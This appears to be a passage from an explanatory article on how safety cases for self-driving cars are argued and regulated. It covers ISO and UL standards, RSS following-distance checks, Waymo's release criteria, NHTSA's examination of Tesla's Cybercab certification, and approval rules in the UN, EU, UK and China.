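By the formula used earlier for deaths, about 30,000 representative encounters without a violation would support the claim with 95% confidence. A team could run that many in simulation, but the result would depend on how accurate the simulator is. The team might manage a few hundred on a track with a real bus.

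A developer could cite training loss as evidence that the policy learned to stop and wait. Suppose a human driver waits 60 seconds for a stopped school bus, and the policy would pull away five seconds too early. At ten decisions a second, the policy agrees with the human on 550 of 600 decisions, or 92%, but the other 50 make up the violation. Covariate shift and the rarity of stopped school buses weaken this evidence further, and the loss doesn't cover remote assistance. At most, a normal loss curve helps show that the training run didn't break down.

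### What the standards add

Four standards shape most safety cases for self-driving cars, and they deal with different ways in which the school-bus claim could fail.

ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. For example, a memory error might change one of the network's parameters so that it no longer detects red lights. Engineers rate such a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a person could prevent the harm. In a car without a driver, nobody on board can step in. The rating determines how rigorously the team must guard against the fault, for instance by running a calculation twice and comparing the results. This comparison does not catch bad training, because a badly trained network will give the same wrong answer both times.

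ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), deals with harm that occurs even though nothing is broken. For example, the camera may work perfectly and still miss the lights in low sun. The standard divides situations into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Developers reduce known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting where it drives, and they search for unknown ones through testing. They can never list the hazards that remain unknown, so they have to argue that these are rare, for example because the last 100,000 varied test encounters revealed no new kind of failure.

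ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both approaches to machine learning. It includes the training data in what engineers must specify and check. For the school-bus claim, they would need to show that the data contain enough stopped buses in rain and darkness, that the labels are right, and that the test recordings don't come from streets the network has memorized. The standard also covers monitoring after release, when buses or streets may change.

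UL 4600 covers the whole safety case. It lists topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and it calls for an independent assessment. The developer must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the car is on the road, such as violations per stopped bus. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so whether a car meets the standard depends on a target that somebody has justified.

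The common aim is to avoid "unreasonable risk", which *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls central to both ISO 26262 and SOTIF, but deciding how much risk is reasonable still requires judgement.

### Safeguards around the policy

A developer doesn't have to show that the policy never makes a dangerous plan if something else reliably stops the car from following it. Many systems therefore check each planned trajectory against rules before the car follows it. If the plan would take the car through a red light or too close to another road user, the car follows the next-best plan or brakes.

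The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its aim is that the car never causes a crash, which is weaker than never being in one. For following another vehicle, the minimum safe distance is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the car's speed and w the speed of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes the worst during the car's response time t, when it may still be accelerating at up to a. The car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as B.

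If both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

If engineers assume that the car will also brake at 8 m/s², the distance drops to about 13 metres. The formula is exact, but it guarantees safety only if those assumptions hold, and they can fail on a wet road.

One objection is that the check often relies on the same perception system as the policy. Suppose the vehicle ahead is standing still, but the perception system estimates its speed at 20 metres per second. The check would require a gap of 40 metres when the car needs 65, so it would approve a gap of 45. If the network misses a pedestrian altogether, the check cannot take that pedestrian into account.

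A safety check can catch bad planning even if it relies on the same image-processing network as the driving policy. In Gao and colleagues' openpilot experiments, a hand-written speed rule that shared the policy's network prevented many front collisions. A check that used data directly from radar or a laser scanner would also catch some perception errors, though heavy rain can impair several sensors at once.

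The other objection is that the check can create new hazards. Suppose that in every million miles the policy makes 10 plans that would cause a crash, and the check stops 9 of them. If it also brakes needlessly 100 times, and 1% of those stops lead to a rear-end collision, the total falls from 10 crashes to 2. If it brakes needlessly 1,000 times, the total rises to 11. Developers can answer this objection only by testing the policy and the check together and counting both kinds of crash.

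A self-driving car's last resort is to stop in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. It may need to do this after a collision or a sensor failure, or when conditions exceed what it can handle. Pulling over on a quiet street is usually safe, but stopping on a railway crossing is not, and a fleet that stops all at once can block traffic across a city, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

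Developers can avoid some hazards by limiting where and when the car drives. These limits are its operational design domain (ODD), for example certain streets in daylight with no more than moderate rain. An ODD makes a safety case easier, because the developer needs evidence only for the conditions inside it. But the car, or the people running the fleet, must notice when conditions change, for example when a road floods during a trip.

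### Waymo's criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, published the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review a release:

- **Hazards and engineering:** system safety, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, the possible severity of software bugs, and the management of remaining risks.
- **Driving:** avoiding collisions that others start, predicted collision rates, improper stops, traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries.
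- **After release:** monitoring the fleet, with the power to suspend service.

Waymo tests collision avoidance by comparing the car with a reference driver in simulated conflicts. To assess collision rates, it combines real and simulated events and compares the result with a human benchmark. The criterion for traffic rules can use the success rate per encounter, which is the measure needed for the school-bus claim.

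Training loss isn't one of Waymo's twelve release criteria. Waymo's reviewers receive a report of measurements that show whether each release is improving, but only as additional information, and Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo doesn't intend to use them as a formal cost function.

The owner of each method reports to a steering committee of senior leaders, and a Safety Board decides whether to release the software. The board can also limit the release by capping the fleet's mileage, favouring cities where the evidence is stronger and installing the software gradually. If a faulty release illegally passes 1 in 100 stopped buses and the fleet meets 4,000 a week, installing it in 5% of the cars would cause about 2 violations in the first week instead of 40. Gradual installation helps only if somebody notices those violations before the software reaches the rest of the fleet. The release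 behind Waymo's school-bus recall had reached most of the fleet before the first known violation.

The criteria are unusually detailed for a company document, but the paper gives no numerical targets. An outsider can't tell whether Waymo set a target for school buses or how close the August release came to meeting one. The people who write and review the safety case work outside the teams that run the tests, but they are still Waymo employees. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide whether a car is ready.

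### US law and the Cybercab

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA sets, and the agency can investigate afterwards. If a safety defect appears, the company must recall the vehicles, often through a software update. States can add requirements, and California requires permits for driverless cars. But Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Covington, notes that there is no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. A company therefore doesn't have to submit a safety case to NHTSA before release.

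On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an examination the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the examination covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and the technical data behind the certification. NHTSA will also consider how far Tesla based the certification on its decision that some standards don't apply to the car.

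Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) points out that one standard requires a foot control for the service brakes, and the Cybercab has none. NHTSA has proposed changing that standard, but Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that existing rules stay in force until the agency finishes revising them.

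NHTSA followed up on 10 September by ordering Tesla to answer under oath by the end of the month, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Tells Tesla It Must Prove Under Oath*. In *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, Rivers (2026) reported on 6 November that Tesla had responded to the 21 questions, but that the public version of its answers contained no information. Opening an examination doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a violation.

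Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* explains that an exemption allows a company to sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that don't fully meet the standards. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, got one this way and had to argue that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied, so an exemption requires some safety evidence before release.

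Even if Tesla's certification holds up, it won't show how well the Cybercab drives, because the standards in dispute cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and turn signals. A car could meet all of them and still illegally pass stopped school buses.

NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving and may include a chapter on safety cases. The guidance is voluntary, and the agency is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarizes papers from international vehicle regulators.

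### Approval before release elsewhere

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. Under these rules, the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Both sets require a safety case, an audited safety management system, testing, and monitoring after release. At the forum's March session, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

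The two texts differ in legal force. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, including Japan and the EU's members. These countries recognize each other's approvals. The regulation wasn't yet in force in late 2026. United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect six months after that unless more than a fifth of them object. The other text, a global technical regulation, is a template for countries such as the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must decide through its own process whether to adopt it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, wants any safety-case requirement to fit the American system. That may be difficult, because US law requires safety standards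 to be objective, and assessing a safety case takes judgement.

The standard for a competent and careful driver is also unclear. Under guidance proposed for the UN rules, a manufacturer could use crash data from real drivers, a model of good driving, or both. These methods can give different results. A robotaxi that rarely crashes could compare well with human crash data even if it repeatedly passed stopped school buses. However, the UN rules also require it to obey traffic law.

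The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, cover safety management, test scenarios, the manufacturer's validation results and data from cars in use. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that these rules also use human driving as the baseline, but do not make clear how to assess anything beyond accident statistics.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorization before it can operate as self-driving. It must be able to drive safely and legally without human control or monitoring. Driving legally means having an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules, so even a harmless violation counts. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second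 half of 2027.

China also requires government approval. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in limited conditions but need a human to take over on request. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the ministry is drafting mandatory standards for Level 3 and for Level 4, which needs no human within its limits. These standards will build on the UN text but set more detailed requirements.

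### Approval after retraining

Regulators mostly treat retraining as a software update. In the US, a company can install a new checkpoint without NHTSA's approval but must recall it if it turns out to have a safety defect. In the UK, the company responsible for an authorized vehicle must make sure it continues to drive safely and legally. China's rules are stricter, at least on paper. A 2022 notice requires the industry ministry's approval for over-the-air updates to automated driving at Level 3 and above.

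In 2024, the UN forum recommended that updates to learned software not significantly change certified functions unless the manufacturer resumes certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024).

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that regulators wouldn't have to reapprove every new model. This would let companies fix faults faster, but regulators would rely on the companies' own processes to catch a bad checkpoint. Japan was concerned that the decisions of end-to-end systems are hard to trace after an accident, and suggested discussing whether these systems need their own requirements.

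It is hard to say when retraining has significantly changed a certified function. Closed-loop regression tests would give a regulator a much better indication than the loss or the number of altered parameters, neither of which would show whether the car still waits for school buses.
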